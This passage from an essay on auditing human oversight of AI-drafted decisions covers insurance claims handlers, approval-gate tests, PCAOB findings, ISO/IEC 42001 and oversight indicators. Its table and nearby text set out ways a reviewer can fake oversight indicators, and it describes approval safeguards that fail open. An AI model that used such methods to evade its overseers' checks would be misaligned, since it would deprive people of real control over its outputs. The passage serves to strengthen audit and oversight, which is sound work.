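| Of those, files with an answer from the garage or customer | 8 | 0 |
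| Wrong drafts | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong drafts the handler caught | 2 | 0 |

Two wrong drafts are too few to judge a handler by. A handler who catches 80% of errors would miss both about 4% of the time. The queries give much better evidence, because situations that call for a question are more common than errors. A handler who raises 80% of the required queries would raise two or fewer out of nine only about once in 3,200 audits.

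The answers are also hard to invent, since the auditor can telephone the garage to check them. Ben could improve his record by having a language model search the files and send the queries for him. That would be useful to the company, which should then automate the step for everyone. After that, a query would no longer be evidence that the handler read the file, and the auditor would have to examine what handlers did with the answers.

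The method covers only what the procedure tells handlers to look for. If the AI system misreads an exclusion and no rule requires a query, both handlers could miss the error and still have perfect records. To find out whether they notice such mistakes, the auditor needs planted errors or a blind second review.

### Checking that a rejection stops the decision

The auditor must also check whether a handler's verdict controls what leaves the company. Jarmak recommends trying to make the approval step fail in a copy of the system where nothing can do harm. The auditor rejects a draft and looks for any other way the letter could still go out. The auditor then changes a draft after approval, lets a request expire, and switches off the software that records approvals. In each case the system should hold the letter back until somebody has approved that exact version.

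Jarmak describes two such faults. In one, an approval queue's scripts let actions through when they failed. In the other, a safeguard stopped working when a program it depended on was missing. A log of approvals would not have revealed either fault, because the people involved may have reviewed everything properly. Tests for such faults take little effort and have clear results, and an auditor can run them without judging how attentive a reviewer was.

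### When auditors accept the signature

The PCAOB inspects a selection of auditors' work. It found serious deficiencies in six of the 64 audits it examined for *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) and in eight audits in a PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG. In five of these 14 audits, one fault was that the auditors had chosen a review to test but had not evaluated the specific steps the reviewers took. Auditors at two of the largest firms were still sometimes making this mistake more than a decade after the guidance.

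One of the KPMG cases closely resembles the approval of AI-written code. A company required somebody to approve changes to a computer system before they went live. The PCAOB reports that the auditors did not evaluate how the approver judged whether the changes had been properly tested. The auditors' test of an automatic check on purchases was also insufficient, because the check relied on data from the same system. In another case, a bank's loan reviewers had not finished their planned reviews for the year, and the auditors did not take this into account.

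Across the four largest audit firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The latest drop would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post favours the second explanation but says any answer is speculative. The PCAOB warns that it selects different kinds of audits each year, so its results are not necessarily comparable over time.

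As with a low override rate, outsiders can't tell whether fewer findings mean better work or weaker checking. Firms can object to a draft of their inspection report, so their clients could test this by asking which findings were removed before publication, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests. A company that hires an auditor to examine its AI reviews could likewise publish the draft findings alongside the final ones.

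Demanding more paperwork is a less promising response. For *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020) held 32 interviews with accounting staff at eight companies and with their auditors. The staff complained that detailed records of a judgement led auditors to ask further questions, which required more records and brought little improvement. Research bodies linked to the audit profession and to finance executives paid for the study, and both groups have an interest in lighter requirements. Even so, the case against more paperwork is stronger now that Ben can use a language model to produce any amount of it with little effort. Repeating a sample of his reviews takes more of the auditor's time but is much harder to fake.

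### Certificates for AI management systems

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Private certification firms check whether a company meets these requirements, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, check the certification firms. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certification firms must be able to do.

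An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not the quality of individual reviews. The standard requires the company to monitor its performance but lets it decide what to measure. One insurer could track the share of planted errors that its handlers catch, while another tracks the share of handlers who have completed their training. Both could be certified, but only the first would know whether its handlers were reading the AI outputs they approve. A customer should therefore ask what the company chose to measure and which of its AI systems the certificate covers.

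More specific standards have been slow to arrive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two that were still in development. One was ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, which was then at the committee stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The other was a framework for trustworthy AI by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. If the European Commission formally recognises a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching duties in the AI Act. If that standard requires only evidence that reviewers have been trained, the company could benefit from this presumption without showing that its reviewers find errors.

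### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between two extremes, a checklist and an empirical test. The checklist turns the AI Act's oversight duties into items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In the empirical test, researchers observe overseers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and correct them properly.

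| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Quick and cheap, and any auditor can use it | Measures whether people catch errors |
| Main cost | May certify oversight that doesn't work | Needs specialists, time and suitable cases |
| Limits | No list can cover every relevant condition | Results may not apply to other workplaces |
| When to repeat it | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps after each update or change of staff |

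How practical empirical tests are depends on the work. If 20 claims handlers each review 30 planted errors at five minutes a draft, the reading takes 50 hours, which a large insurer can easily spare. A small firm with two recruiters would struggle to test them at all, since it may not see enough applicants in a year. Langer and colleagues also point out that some harms have no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that a decision can't always satisfy at once, so an auditor can't simply count how many unfair decisions a recruiter missed.

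Their suggested compromise is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. This would miss Ben, whose checklist results are clear because he has had the training, knows what automation bias is, and has a stop button. It would be better to choose reviews for testing by how much harm a missed error could do, and to add a few at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a test.

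Langer and colleagues also worry that companies will justify whatever oversight they have, since almost any form of it can look like the best possible one in hindsight. A company can address this by committing to a target in advance. If it writes down in January that its handlers should catch at least 80% of wrong amounts, an auditor can hold it to that figure in June.

### Indicators of effective review and how to fake them

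Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective human review, with at least one indicator for each, chosen to make failures visible. The list is close to a ready-made audit plan. The first two columns of the table paraphrase it, and the third considers how a company full of people like Ben could still produce a good result.

| Condition | Indicator | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
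| Competence | Planted errors caught without AI help | Hard, unless the company picks easy errors |
| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue | Leave files open, then approve everything |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | Have software fill in every field |
| Judgement before seeing the AI answer | Share of decisions with an earlier verdict, and how often the two differ | Enter a guess |
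| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time | Hard, if reviewers can't recognise them |
| Vigilance | Override rate compared with the AI error rate | Reject the right number at random |
| Independence from the AI team | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Redraw the chart and keep the informal pressure |
| Authority to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in a drill | Easy in the company's own log, hard if the auditor runs the drill |

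Bad reviewing can even improve some of these indicators. Ben's queue is always short because he approves drafts as fast as they arrive. If he guesses before seeing the AI system's answer, he will disagree with it more often than Anna does and so look more independent. If the company reports the median review time, as Ghanem suggests, that figure is also a poor guide. A handler who spends five minutes on 51 drafts and one second on the other 49 has a median of five minutes.

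Ghanem adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing. This claim is too strong when errors are rare, because an attentive reviewer may have nothing to correct in hundreds of cases.

Indicators that are easy to fake are still useful because they can reveal failures that nobody has tried to hide, and most overloaded companies have nobody as cunning as Ben to hide them. An auditor who finds a queue of 3,000 drafts, a missing field or a review time of two seconds would know where to look first. But a good result on these indicators should count for little, and the auditor should base the conclusion mainly on the planted errors and the drill.

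Planted errors are a reliable check only if the people who run the test can be trusted. A company that tests itself can choose easy errors, warn its staff or leave out months with poor results. The PCAOB notes that people who test a control are less objective if they report to those responsible for it. The auditor should therefore choose the errors and the dates, and receive the raw results directly from the software. Missing results also need an explanation, since the American airports that had switched off threat image projection had no scores that could show poor performance.
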